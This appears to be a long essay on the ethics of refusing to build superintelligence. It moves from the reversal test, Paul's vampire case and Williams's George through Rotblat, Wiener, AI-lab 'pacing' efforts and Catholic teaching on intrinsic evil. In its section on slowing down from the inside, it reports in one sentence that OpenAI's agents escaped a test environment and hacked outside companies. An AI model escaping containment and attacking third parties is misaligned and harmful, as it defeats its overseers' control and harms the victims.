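Bostrom and Ord would ask anyone who thinks it would be bad to increase some quantity, such as intelligence or length of life, whether it would be good to reduce it. Someone who says that this would be bad too is claiming that the present amount is better than anything slightly above or below it. Few possible amounts can have that property, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if the present one did, and the person needs to explain why it does. The President's Council worried that much longer lives might be worth less,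 but it also said that it would not want to shorten present lifespans. Bostrom and Ord think it should have explained why the present maximum is right.

Bostrom and Ord accept that making everyone four inches taller might do no good, because builders and tailors have fitted the world to people of the present height. To deal with objections of this kind, they add a double reversal test. Suppose something in the environment is about to shorten healthy lives, and a treatment that slows ageing would exactly cancel the effect. Most people would take the treatment. Years later the danger disappears, and those who took the treatment can now expect to live longer than people do today. If longer lives are worse, they should take up heavy smoking to return to the old lifespan. Nobody would recommend that, so it is hard to maintain that longer lives would be bad overall.

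This is a powerful argument against the council's worries about ageing. It also counts against the view that the world contains about the right amount of hardship for people to feel needed. A life with no difficulties might be worse than a life with some, but it would be very surprising if the best amount included as much malaria as there is today.

The tests are weaker against the objection about self-government. Someone who thinks computers already decide too much would pass the first test. Bostrom and Ord allow that Sandel may pass it this way, because he seems to think that parents already have too much influence over their children's traits. The tests also require a quantity that can rise or fall by degrees, and they are less conclusive about very large changes. Whether the public has the last word is not a matter of degree, so a person might welcome machine advice on many more questions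 and still object to machines having the last word.

Opponents of change may also underestimate how well people adapt. Bostrom and Ord cite evidence that people expect their emotional reactions to future events to last longer than they do. Someone who dreads a world without useful work would probably grieve for a while and then find other things to enjoy. This is a good answer to the fear that people would be miserable, but not to Nozick's argument, because the deceived husband in his example isn't miserable either.

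### Who pays for the meaning?

People who find meaning in human limits are often not the ones who suffer most from them. In a footnote to *Deep Utopia*, quoted in Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2024), Bostrom imagines advanced aliens who arrive on Earth and insist on preserving the "natural splendor" of its ecosystem, including its predators, among whom they count human psychopaths. The aliens' admiration may be sincere, but it would not comfort the predators' victims.

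The President's Council on Bioethics anticipated a similar complaint, that it was worrying about a brave new world while millions were dying of AIDS, malaria and malnutrition. It also noted that in 2002 Americans spent about a billion dollars on drugs for baldness, roughly ten times the amount spent on research to cure malaria.

Sandel and the council can reply that they want those people cured. That is enough if medicine can arrive without the other changes the technology would bring, as it might with narrower tools. If it can't, a healthy person's sense of purpose seems a very weak reason to let somebody else's child die. A man who wants to grow old naturally can refuse the treatment for himself, but people who value being needed can't protect that good by their own refusal, because the nurse is needed only if other people go without the machine.

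Self-government is a stronger reason to refuse, because the sick would lose it too. Some of them might think it worth risking their lives for, as people who fought for the vote or for national independence did. But those people volunteered, and a dying patient who would gladly give up the vote for ten more years of life has a serious complaint against anyone who refuses the technology on the patient's behalf.

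### Choosing to become a vampire

So far the argument has assumed that people can tell whether the new world would be better. In *Transformative Experience*, the philosopher L. A. Paul (2014) casts doubt on this with a story about someone who has a single chance to become a vampire. Modern vampires are respectable and drink only the blood of humanely farmed animals, and they are immortal, fast and strong. All of her friends and relatives have already changed. They tell her it is the best thing that has ever happened to them, but that she can't understand what it is like until she has done it.

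She can't decide whether to become a vampire by imagining each life and picking the one she would prefer. To judge how good a vampire's life would be for her, she has to know what it is like, and she can find out only by becoming one. A reviewer of Paul's book *Transformative Experience* calls this the argument from radical ignorance. As an article on the Oxford University Press blog points out, she can't rationally refuse on this basis either, because she doesn't know what she would be missing.

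A second difficulty would remain even if she could see both lives clearly. Suppose that as a human she would rate a human life 8 out of 10 and a vampire's life 3, and that as a vampire she would reverse the scores. She will then be glad of her choice whichever life she chooses. She should expect her friends to be enthusiastic whether becoming a vampire is wonderful or mainly changes what people find wonderful.

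The team faces the same difficulty when it promises a good outcome. People who grow up under the machine may honestly say that they would hate to go back to elections. If their approval is all that matters, a machine that could shape people's values could make almost any future count as good. But if only today's values matter, outgrowing a prejudice could never count as an improvement. Bostrom and Ord point out that children change profoundly as they grow up and that nobody thinks this is bad for them, even though a six-year-old might not value what they will enjoy as an adult.

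Some changes are good by both sets of values. A mother who wants her child to survive malaria will still want it after the machine has transformed her society. The difficulty therefore hardly affects the medical half of the team's plan, but it matters a great deal for the political half and most of all for any plan to alter human nature. It also gives builders a reason to move in reversible steps, though this is only a partial remedy because each step may change the people who have to judge the next.

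In *Transformative Choices*, Ruth Chang argues that cases like Paul's raise no difficulty for standard theories of rational choice. People can get around the first problem by choosing for reasons other than what a life would feel like. A person can refuse to own slaves without knowing what owning them feels like. Similarly, someone who believes that people ought to govern themselves can turn down the machine without knowing how pleasant its rule would be.

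### Does the refusal rest on outcomes after all?

Someone who refuses the technology because of losses of this kind still seems to be objecting to its outcome. If the losses matter, then the outcome was not as good as the team said.

Suppose for the sake of argument that values can be put into numbers, and that the machine's benefits are worth 100 while the loss of self-government takes away 130. The outcome is then bad overall, and declining to build is contingent refusal, even if the refuser speaks of dignity instead of danger. Now suppose the loss takes away only 30. The outcome is good overall, so anyone who decides by outcomes alone should accept the loss, though it is still real and people may rightly mourn it. In neither case does the loss justify turning down an outcome that is good overall. A refuser may object that health and self-government can't be measured on one scale. That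 may well be true, but it is only a reason to doubt that the outcome is good overall.

So the losses that come with a good outcome can't by themselves justify refusing a technology on principle. Someone who refuses on principle also has to argue that some losses are wrong to inflict, as well as bad to suffer. For example, self-government could disappear because people lose interest over a century until nobody votes, or because a team builds a machine that takes over for good. The loss may be equally great in both cases, but many people would think that only the team had done something wrong.

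This can be true even if everyone alive agreed to the machine. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that nobody may sell themselves into slavery, because doing so uses freedom to abolish it. Someone might similarly think that no generation may permanently give away its descendants' power to govern themselves. That moral constraint could hold even if the descendants would be better off.

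### Turning a constraint into a ranking

Some philosophers think that even this can be described in terms of outcomes. James Dreier (1993), in *Structures of Normative Theories*, and Douglas Portmore (2007), in *Consequentializing Moral Theories*, explain how to "consequentialize" a moral view. They count whatever makes an act wrong on that view as something that makes the outcome worse. An outcome includes the act that leads to it, so a history in which the team takes away self-government can rank below one in which people merely lose it. Bostrom and Ord similarly allow, in a footnote, that a state of affairs might be worth less if somebody broke a constraint to bring it about.

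The difficulty is to find a ranking that gives the right answer for everyone. Suppose that it is wrong to put a machine in permanent charge of a town. Two engineers, Ben and Carla, are each about to do this. A third engineer, Anna, can stop them both, but only by doing it to another town of the same size. If the constraint holds, Anna must not. A ranking that agrees must therefore place

Ben and Carla do it

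above

Anna does it.

But the constraint also applies to Ben. If he could stop Anna and Carla only by doing it himself, he must not, so the ranking must also place "Anna and Carla do it" above "Ben does it". An impartial ranking doesn't depend on who does what, so it can meet both requirements only by placing two towns under machines above one. That is absurd, because talking Carla out of her plan would then make the world worse.

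Giving each violation more weight doesn't change the result. If one violation makes the world worse by a million units, two make it worse by two million, so going ahead is still Anna's better option in an impartial ranking.

Dreier and Portmore therefore let the ranking vary from person to person. In Anna's ranking, the outcome in which she does it comes below the outcome in which Ben and Carla do, while in Ben's, his own act comes lower. The rankings may also have to vary over time. If Anna must not do it today even to prevent herself from doing it twice next year, today's act has to come lowest in her ranking today.

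With enough freedom of this kind, almost any refusal can be described as a preference among outcomes, but that doesn't make the refusal depend on a bad result. When Bostrom calls an outcome good, he means that people would have longer and better lives, whoever brought it about. Anna can agree that the outcome would be good in that sense and still rank her own part in it last. She ranks it last because she thinks it would be wrong, so the ranking can't explain why she thinks so.

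Portmore thinks the method does more than translate. He wants to keep the idea that it is never wrong to bring about the best available outcome, which many people find hard to deny, while agreeing with ordinary convictions about constraints. Mark Schroeder (2007), in *Teleology, Agent-Relative Value, and "Good"*, objects that this idea is attractive only when "best" has its ordinary meaning, which does not vary from one person to another. That seems right. Anna's neighbour, who is not involved, could reasonably hope that Anna will go ahead, because one town would then lose its self-government instead of two, and still think that Anna is right to refuse.

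## Should a person refuse if someone else will build it anyway?

Anna's refusal to put a machine in charge of one town leaves machines in charge of two others. Most people who consider turning down a job building a technology face a more ordinary version of her problem. If they say no, the employer will hire someone else, and the technology will arrive anyway.

The standard example comes from Bernard Williams's *Against Utilitarianism*. George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find work. His health is poor, his wife has to work, and the strain is damaging their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical weapons. George says he can't accept, because he opposes chemical warfare. The older man isn't keen on chemical warfare either, but he points out that if George refuses, the laboratory will continue and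 the job will go to another young chemist, who has no such scruples and will probably push the research harder than George would.

A consequentialist who considers only these facts will tell George to take the job, since his family would be better off and the weapons would be developed more slowly. This advice relies on negative responsibility, the idea that one is as responsible for what one fails to prevent as for what one does. On this view, if George lets the keener chemist take the job, he is as responsible for the extra weapons as if he had made them himself.

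### Integrity and complicity

Williams thinks this leaves out most people's belief that each of us is specially responsible for what we do ourselves. If George turns down the job and his rival invents a deadlier gas, the gas comes from the rival's aims and work. George has built part of his life around opposing such weapons. Under utilitarianism, the form of consequentialism on which people should maximise total well-being, his opposition is one preference among millions, and he should set it aside whenever other people's plans mean that doing so would increase the total. Williams finds it absurd to ask this of him. If George complied, he would lose his integrity, which here refers mainly to the fit between a person's deepest commitments and actions, rather than to honesty.

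Williams thinks George is right to refuse, but his objection to utilitarianism also applies when it gives the right answer. In his second example, a traveller called Jim meets an army captain who is about to shoot twenty innocent villagers. The captain offers to free nineteen of them if Jim, as an honoured guest, shoots one. The villagers beg Jim to accept, and Williams agrees with the utilitarian that he probably should. But he objects to the idea that this is obvious and that it makes no difference who does the killing. A theory can reach the right verdict and still leave out most of what makes the choice hard. Williams therefore gives engineers a reason not to treat "someone else will do it" as settling the question, but he doesn't give them general permission to refuse.

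Williams thinks a utilitarian can't excuse George from taking the job by counting the guilt he would feel in the laboratory. If taking the job is right, George's guilt is irrational by utilitarian standards. A utilitarian who counts irrational feelings must also count the disgust of bigots who can't bear to live near a harmless minority, and with enough bigots, their disgust could justify driving the minority out.

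A better utilitarian reply is that a commitment like George's shapes decades of votes, marches and conversations. If the commitment does good, dropping it could lose more good than the job would bring. A person can also be committed above all to doing the most good, and that person would keep their integrity by taking the job.

A chemist who loves chemical weapons acts with integrity when he works on them, so integrity alone can't tell people which projects are wrong. It may explain why they shouldn't join in a wrong merely because others will. George has an obvious reason to object to chemical weapons. An engineer who won't help build a superintelligence that would turn out well needs some other reason, such as that nobody consented or that people would lose the power to govern themselves. If she has one, it doesn't stop applying just because a rival company will build the superintelligence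 anyway.

Complicity, or sharing in the guilt of a wrong that others commit, raises the same issue. According to *Indignity of Nazi data*, a paper on the use of results from Nazi experiments, a utilitarian sees no complicity where a person's act doesn't affect the result. Legally, only aiding or abetting counts. The medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas distinguished nine kinds of complicity, including flattering wrongdoers and failing to denounce them, and the Buddhist idea of right livelihood also concerns whether the work itself is right. On these wider views, George could be complicit in the laboratory's research even if he slowed it down. But by Aquinas's standard, he might also be complicit if he turned the job down and said nothing.

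### "If I don't do it, someone else will"

The philosopher Jonathan Glover (1975) examined the older chemist's argument in *It makes no difference whether or not I do it* and pointed out that it would excuse almost anything. Somebody is always willing to work as a hired killer or run a gas chamber, so any applicant for either job could say that taking it made no difference. Yet people who judge acts by their results find the excuse very hard to reject.

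Glover distinguishes making no difference from making a tiny one. Suppose a hundred bandits each steal one villager's lunch, a bowl of a hundred beans. The next week, each bandit instead takes one bean from each of the hundred bowls. Nobody could notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit can tell himself that he has harmed nobody, but the villagers go just as hungry. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the harm, or one whole lunch. Likewise, an engineer who writes a small part of a dangerous system can't excuse herself on the grounds that her part is small.

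This doesn't help if the work would go ahead just as fast without her. A common response is to ask what would happen if everybody did the same. Following David Lyons, Glover argues that the answer depends on how fully one describes what everybody does. Fully described, George's choice is to accept weapons work that an equally able chemist would otherwise take, and if every chemist did that, nothing would change. Leaving out such facts can be dangerous, because a country that asked only what would happen if every country disarmed might disarm alone and be destroyed.

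Glover thinks the side effects are more likely to provide reasons to refuse. George might find more useful research elsewhere, whereas his rival, who doesn't choose jobs for their social value, probably wouldn't. A chemist who takes weapons work makes it more respectable among colleagues who look up to him, while refusing on principle makes it slightly less respectable and lets him campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. Someone who takes the job intending to work as slowly as possible has to deceive people every day, and the habit may spread to the rest of his life.

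But Glover admits that side effects won't always favour refusal. An obscure scientist with a large family, no influence and almost no chance of other work may do better to accept. Nikhil Venkatesh, in *Utilitarianism and the Social Nature of Persons*, says that such cases expose a tension between the utilitarian aims of making a difference and achieving the best outcome. A hundred scientists could each judge correctly that refusing would change nothing, and together produce a weapon that none of them wanted. Venkatesh proposes a collectivist form of utilitarianism that draws on the importance socialists attach to people's connections with each other.

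The excuse also requires a more confident prediction than most people can make. Suppose George would advance the weapons 80% as fast as his rival. Taking the job then reduces the expected harm from weapons only if the rival is more than 80% likely to take it otherwise. If there is a one-in-four chance that the post would stay empty, George should refuse even on utilitarian grounds, unless his family's needs outweigh the extra expected harm.

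### Is it self-indulgent to refuse?

If George refuses even though he expects this to lead to worse weapons, he seems to be keeping his own conscience clear while letting other people suffer. Glover names this attitude after Alexander Solzhenitsyn, the Soviet dissident, who said in his Nobel lecture that lies might come into the world and even rule it, but not through him. Glover compares it to a story in *The Brothers Karamazov*. A guardian angel is pulling a wicked old woman out of a lake of fire with an onion, because she once gave one to a beggar. When other sinners catch hold of her, she kicks them away, saying that the onion is hers. The onion then breaks, and she falls back in.

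The comparison is funny but partly unfair, as Glover's own discussion of Jim suggests. If Jim said that he simply couldn't bring himself to shoot anyone, his concern would be killing, and Glover would see an admirable trait that influenced him too strongly. If Jim said he had read Bernard Williams and must preserve his integrity even if nineteen people died, his concern would be himself, and he would be like the woman with the onion. An engineer who refuses because nobody asked the people her machine would govern is thinking about those people, so she isn't being vain, though she may be mistaken.

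*Why Conscience Matters*, a paper on conscientious objection in medicine, offers another defence. People who repeatedly betray the commitments that make their lives worthwhile can lose their sense of purpose and of who they are. This is a good answer to the charge that refusers merely want to avoid an unpleasant feeling. But the harm is still to the refuser, and Jim would struggle to justify to the nineteen families putting it above their relatives' lives.

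The medical ethics paper *Do not harm* adds that a belief can be central to someone's life without being unique to them. A doctor's conviction that it is wrong to harm people is still her own even though nearly everybody shares it. This also weakens the charge of narcissism, since someone who follows a rule she thinks everyone should follow isn't claiming to be special.

Glover suspects that people accept Solzhenitsyn's principle because they admire his courage. That is a fair warning, since people can courageously follow a mistaken principle. He also doubts the principle because it relies on the view that doing harm is worse than allowing the same harm. Most people accept that view in the case of the surgeon and the five patients, so they have less reason to share his doubt.

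### Two scientists who refused

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the atomic bomb project because he feared that someone else would build the bomb first. In an interview held by the National Security Archive, he recalled that he thought of such a weapon in February 1939 and tried to put it out of his mind, but worried that other scientists, especially Germans, might not have the same scruples. In an essay quoted in the Nuclear Museum's *Manhattan Project Spotlight*, he wrote that the idea of using his knowledge in this way was "abhorrent to me". But he persuaded himself that Germany would not dare to use its own bomb if the Allies could threaten to retaliate. *Leaving Manhatten Project* (Miller, 2005) reproduces this part of the essay, in which Rotblat says he never imagined that the Allies should use theirs.

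Rotblat describes in *Rotblat Account* how this reason stopped applying. In March 1944 General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, said over dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, who were then allies. Late that year it became clear that the Germans had abandoned their own project. Rotblat asked to leave, and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. Holdren's *Retrospective* calls him the only scientist who left on moral grounds once it was clear that Germany would not succeed.

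Many of his colleagues had also joined out of fear of Germany, and Rotblat wondered why they stayed. Most often, they said they were curious whether the theory would work. Some thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers. He thought these people at least had a social conscience, but that most scientists were content to let others decide how to use their work.

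Rotblat's departure had no visible effect on the bomb, which his former colleagues tested less than seven months later. The project's security staff also kept it from setting an example. They had a thick dossier of allegations that he planned to take the bomb's secrets to the Soviets. The chief of intelligence conceded that the dossier was worthless, but still insisted that Rotblat tell nobody why he was leaving. The official story was that he was worried about his wife in Poland. Glover hopes that a principled refusal will change the moral climate among scientists, but that can happen only if they hear about it.

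Rotblat had more influence later. He moved into medical physics and helped found an association of British atomic scientists, and his work with Bertrand Russell led to the Pugwash Conferences on the dangers of nuclear weapons. He and Pugwash shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize. It is hard to say how much of this depended on his leaving the project early, since Pugwash also included colleagues who had stayed. Rotblat admitted that he was no absolute pacifist and might join such a project again in a similar situation. His refusal depended on whether someone else was building the bomb.

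The mathematician Norbert Wiener publicly refused to give a researcher on an aircraft company's missile project a paper he had written for the government during the war. In his reply, printed in the *Atlantic Monthly* as *A Scientist Rebels* (Wiener, 1947), he wrote that Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown that providing scientific information is not necessarily innocent. He thought that spreading knowledge of a weapon made its use practically certain, and that guided missiles could serve only to kill foreign civilians indiscriminately. He added that he did not expect to publish any future work that might do damage in the hands of "irresponsible militarists".

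Wiener knew that withholding his paper wouldn't stop the missile project, because the company could get it elsewhere with enough effort. He called his refusal a protest "pro forma" and welcomed the chance to raise the moral issue. He drew other scientists' attention to his letter so that they could decide for themselves before anyone asked them for similar help. Fenwick's *Pure Science* (1947), published in the socialist newspaper *Labor Action*, called the refusal honourable but "of limited utility", and said that people with lower moral standards and more consistent logic had attacked it successfully.

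Fenwick's verdict seems fair. Governments went on to build guided missiles in large numbers. Wiener's claim that missiles offer no protection also ignored deterrence, which was Rotblat's reason for working on the bomb. But Wiener could at least explain himself to other scientists while they still had a choice, whereas Rotblat had to promise not to.

### Joining a company to make AI safer

AI companies now use a more hopeful version of the older chemist's argument. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote that not building AI would deprive humanity of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast would be reckless. Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace* quotes his account of Anthropic's "middle way", in which the company tries to show that careful developers can succeed commercially, so that its competitors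 have to compete on safety too. Amodei calls this a race to the top. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by the blogger Zvi, quotes a later essay in which Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices won them over. He says that once a few recruits have done so, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives a much bleaker version of this argument. In November 2025 he left the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy to help Anthropic design the character of its model Claude. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he puts the chance that the technology Anthropic is building will destroy humanity's entire future at 10% or more, and thinks that Anthropic itself might cause the disaster. He says that no company has an adequate plan for building superintelligence,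 and that a wiser world would not currently let any of them try. He thinks the medical and economic benefits do not justify the present risk, and that the only viable justification is that someone else might build it instead.

Carlsmith is joining Anthropic because he thinks that leading AI companies are better placed than outsiders to study their most advanced models for frightening behaviour, publish what they find and support regulation with the credibility of people who know the technology. He thinks that Anthropic is unusually likely to do these things and that they outweigh its contribution to the race, although he is less sure of this than he would like. He also thinks it can be right to work for an organisation that does more harm than good. Employees should normally expect to strengthen whatever their employer is doing, but some people's work may counteract it.

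This argument is better than the one George heard. George would be doing the same harmful research as his rival, only more slowly, whereas Carlsmith hopes to make the product less dangerous. But his argument answers only objections about danger. People who think that nobody may build a superintelligence without humanity's consent will still object when a careful company builds it. Carlsmith partly agrees with them, since he thinks no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk on everyone.

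### The race and the view from inside

A company that joins a race to make it safer may also make it faster. Zvi argues that by racing towards superintelligence so that it can lead a "race to the top" on safety, Anthropic pushes its rivals to compete on both. If its safety practices are inadequate, as he believes, spreading them does little to make up for the extra speed. He adds that a company can set a good example from second place. Carlsmith thinks the world would be worse without Anthropic, but he recognises that this is hard to judge, because its staff would otherwise be doing something else, perhaps safety work at other companies.

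Every competitor can also make the same argument. Anthropic can point to authoritarian states, its American rivals can point to Anthropic, and a Chinese laboratory can point to all of them. Each may be right that the others will continue, and together they may build something that many of their own staff think nobody should build yet. Carlsmith rejects the reply that Anthropic should follow the policy it wants every company to follow. He argues that some competitors seem determined to go ahead whatever anyone else does, so Anthropic's choice would not influence theirs. That is a good reason not to stop alone in the hope that others will follow, but it doesn't count against offering to stop if they do.

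Glover saw that his view could be dangerous if it became popular, because most people don't reason subtly and tend to favour themselves. He was willing to accept that people might sometimes have to keep a correct moral view secret. AI companies can hardly keep the argument secret, since their leaders publish it in essays.

People who join a company to change it may also come to adopt its views. Many of Rotblat's colleagues joined the bomb project to stop Hitler and stayed to see whether the bomb would work. Carlsmith takes this danger seriously. He plans to keep in touch with people who disagree with Anthropic, and he wants to arrange his finances so that he can afford to leave. He needs the company's approval to publish about his work there but can otherwise write freely. He published his doubts partly so that nobody would mistake his joining for a full endorsement. Religious advisers to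 AI companies risk the same misunderstanding.

A reader of *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* asked Carlsmith why he was comfortable taking shares in Anthropic, when his work might lead him to conclude that further training was unsafe, which could cost him a large sum. Carlsmith admits that the incentive could distort his judgement, and declining the shares would be easier than trying to ignore them.

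*Remembering Joseph Rotblat born on this day in 1908*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends that before starting a major project, people write down why they are doing it and what should make them leave, and if possible show this to someone they trust. Rotblat knew exactly why he had joined, so he could tell when the reason was gone. Carlsmith says he would have a strong reason to leave if he could no longer write as he wished. He also says that Anthropic may one day have to drop out of the race, but he doesn't say how to tell when that time has come.

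### When does refusal change the result?

In George's case, a keener chemist would take the job if he refused, but refusing can achieve more when the employer needs rare skills. If a project needs 25 specialists and only 30 people in the world are qualified, six refusals are enough to delay it. But rare skills also make engagement more valuable. Carlsmith believes he is especially well suited to working on Claude's character. If so, his refusal would hurt Anthropic more than most people's would, but Claude might also turn out worse.

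A public refusal can also influence people who would never hear of a private one. Glover wrote that "acts of moral independence" help weaken social pressure and undue respect for the powerful. He thought someone as famous as Bertrand Russell could have a huge effect this way, while most people would have very little. But most people's refusals can still matter if each one makes the next a little easier, as a small political party attracts more voters once it seems to have a chance.

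In 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, says that Coxon's resignation and a tweet made concerns about AI safety mainstream. Charles Harding had made a quieter refusal, pledging online not to seek work at five leading AI companies or their subsidiaries for at least five years from January 2026. Harding felt a bit silly about the pledge, being neither notable nor influential and having seen no one else make one. Someone who resigns will probably get more attention than someone who never applied. This gives people a weak reason to join a company they distrust, since they may never leave.

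Pledges are more useful when people make them together. Suppose two companies can each race or slow down. Each values the result at 3 if both slow down and at 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each company does better by racing, whatever the other does (4 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0), but both would be better off if both slowed down than if both raced. This is a prisoner's dilemma, the term Axios uses in its headline *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A promise to slow down is of little use here unless someone can punish whoever breaks it.

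But suppose each company values racing alone at only 2, because it fears losing control of what it builds. It will still race if it expects the other to race, but if the other slows down, it will prefer to slow down too (3 instead of 2). Each company then only needs to be confident that the other will keep its word, and inspections could provide that confidence. Executives who say they want to slow down together are in effect claiming to have these preferences.

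Anthropic's 2026 dispute with the Pentagon resembled George's case, with companies in place of chemists. Anthropic refused to let its technology be used for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk. OpenAI and Google were reportedly negotiating to accept the arrangement Anthropic had rejected. According to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*, nearly a thousand employees of the two companies signed a letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", urging their employers to resist.

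If every capable company refuses, a customer can no longer tell any of them that a competitor will do the work. Employees could put more pressure on a company by promising to resign. They could make that promise less risky by agreeing that nobody has to leave unless, say, 500 others do too.

### Slowing down from the inside

On 28 July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked at least two outside companies. akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, counted 1,134 signatories on the day the statement was published, 267 of them anonymous. By the next day there were more than 1,200, including senior executives, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

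The signatories warned that AI development might accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control it, and that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* records that they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown. They did not ask for a stop or a pause, and The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that they disagreed among themselves. According to Zvi, OpenAI endorsed the statement as a company, saying that AI development might one day accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it.

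The statement was hardly a refusal, since it didn't commit anyone to slow down, turn down work or resign. But it was a sensible attempt to change the conditions that make refusal seem pointless. If governments could verify that every company had slowed down, no company could argue that its own restraint would just let someone else take the lead. The lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws made a similar point in a September statement on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026). They called on the companies to work together and said that coordinated efforts to pace AI were probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

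On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed three steps. Each company would give independent evaluators the kind of access its employees have, to check whether it kept its safety commitments. Companies in democratic countries would agree on standards and limits to the rate of progress. Democratic governments would seek cooperation with authoritarian states. Amodei committed Anthropic to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman promised that day that OpenAI would do the same, as Financial Express' *We must slow the pace* (2026) reported.

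Evaluators could help companies that would slow down if they trusted each other, but they can't restrain a government that is determined to win. Alberto reports that Donald Trump rejected a slowdown and that the Chinese newspaper Global Times described Amodei's call as an attempt to curb China's AI development. That suspicion had some basis, since Amodei supported restricting China's access to advanced chips and did not want a slowdown to let China overtake the United States and its allies, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

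Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) describes the legislation Amodei then proposed on 30 November. Companies would have to assess the risks of advanced models before training them, and the government could block any that independent tests found unsafe. Companies might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help develop its successor. Anthropic had already adopted a 14-day wait, exempting safety work, and had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

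According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay is better evidence of sincerity than a signature, because Anthropic loses the time whether or not anyone else slows down. There is little sign yet that it has persuaded competitors to slow down. Google had released four new frontier models since mid-October.

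Critics disagreed about whether Amodei's proposals went too far or did too little. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, complained that Amodei had no plan for controlling the regulators, and that rules written for companies with large legal teams would keep newcomers out. Representative Greg Casar wanted a ban on AI too powerful for humans to control. Amodei responds to such calls in his essay, where he says he thinks stopping or pausing is neither feasible nor desirable, but that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible.

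That promise is a contingent refusal, and only Anthropic decides whether the condition holds. If a law barred every company, and a treaty every country, from building superintelligence, Anthropic could no longer defend building it by saying that someone else would. Carlsmith thinks everyone should then wait until they understand far better how to build it safely. Amodei could still cite the benefits as a reason to build it, and an engineer who objects that nobody consented would still have that reason to refuse.

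## How have Christian thinkers argued for refusal?

An engineer who won't build something that a rival will build anyway needs a reason that doesn't depend on what the rival does. Christians have a long tradition of such reasons, because many of the people they honour refused to do something even when refusing achieved nothing. John Paul II (1993), in *Veritatis Splendor*, recalls the early Christians who died rather than even pretend to worship the emperor by burning incense before his statue. The incense would have hurt nobody, and emperor worship continued without them.

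Christian opponents of nuclear weapons, genetic engineering and now AI have argued that building a technology can be evil in itself, that it can be idolatry or "playing God", and that Christians should give up power they could have had. Assuming that everything would turn out well weakens some of these arguments much more than others.

### Doing evil that good may come

Saint Paul complains that some people accuse him of teaching that we may do evil so that good will come, and says that their condemnation is just (Romans 3:8). Catholic theologians drew from this remark the general principle that we may not do evil to bring about good. In *Veritatis Splendor*, an encyclical (a pope's letter setting out church teaching), John Paul II argues that some acts are "intrinsically evil", meaning wrong whatever the circumstances and however good the intention. Whether an act is intrinsically evil depends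 on its "object", the kind of behaviour a person directly chooses, rather than on what they hope to achieve by it. He borrows from Thomas Aquinas the example of someone who robs to feed the poor. The purpose is good, but the person has still chosen to rob.

This is a moral constraint with no threshold. Consequences can make an evil act less grave but not permissible, even if a million lives depend on it. John Paul II was writing against Catholic theologians known as proportionalists, who thought that nobody could call a concrete act wrong before weighing the good and harm it would do. One of his replies was that nobody can work out all the effects of an act, so this weighing can't be the basis of an absolute duty. That is a fair reply to confident forecasts about superintelligence, but it doesn't apply if the outcome is known to be good. His main claim doesn't need it, since robbing someone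 to feed the poor is still robbery even if the poor are certain to get the food.

This principle is hard to apply to a technology. The University of Vienna's *The Origin(s), Meaning, and Relevance* reproduces a passage in which Aquinas gives theft, adultery and murder as examples of acts that are evil in themselves. John Paul II quotes a longer list from the Second Vatican Council, the assembly of bishops that met from 1962 to 1965. The Council's list includes genocide, torture, slavery and degrading conditions of work. These are all things that people do to themselves or to each other. The list does not include making a machine or making something more intelligent than oneself.

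Someone who cites Romans 3:8 against superintelligence therefore has to say what is evil about building it. It might be evil because it stakes the lives of eight billion people who never agreed, or because it puts humanity under a ruler it can never remove. But these are the same objections about gambling, consent and self-government. Romans 3:8 adds only that if one of them is right, and building superintelligence is evil in itself, no benefit is large enough to justify it.

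Builders can also redescribe what they do so that it doesn't break a moral rule. Aquinas held that a starving person who takes food from someone with plenty isn't stealing, because in extreme need people may use whatever will keep them alive. On this view, the rule against theft doesn't apply when Maria takes her neighbour's car to save a bleeding child. Catholics can therefore reach many of the same verdicts as threshold deontologists without admitting any exceptions to the rule. A builder might similarly say that a gamble on behalf of the dying is a rescue. But Aquinas thought that the rich already owed their surplus to the poor. Nobody's life is surplus, so the comparison fails if the machine might kill people, and if the machine is safe, the builder isn't gambling and doesn't need the argument.

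### From deterrence to disarmament

Catholics have applied this principle most carefully to nuclear weapons. The Second Vatican Council condemned any act of war aimed indiscriminately at destroying whole cities along with their people. In *The Challenge of Peace* (1983), the Catholic bishops of the United States concluded that a country may not do this even in retaliation for an attack on its own cities. They also could not see any situation that would justify starting a nuclear war, however small. They found it much harder to decide whether a country may keep nuclear weapons and threaten to use them as a deterrent, when it would be wrong to carry out the threat.

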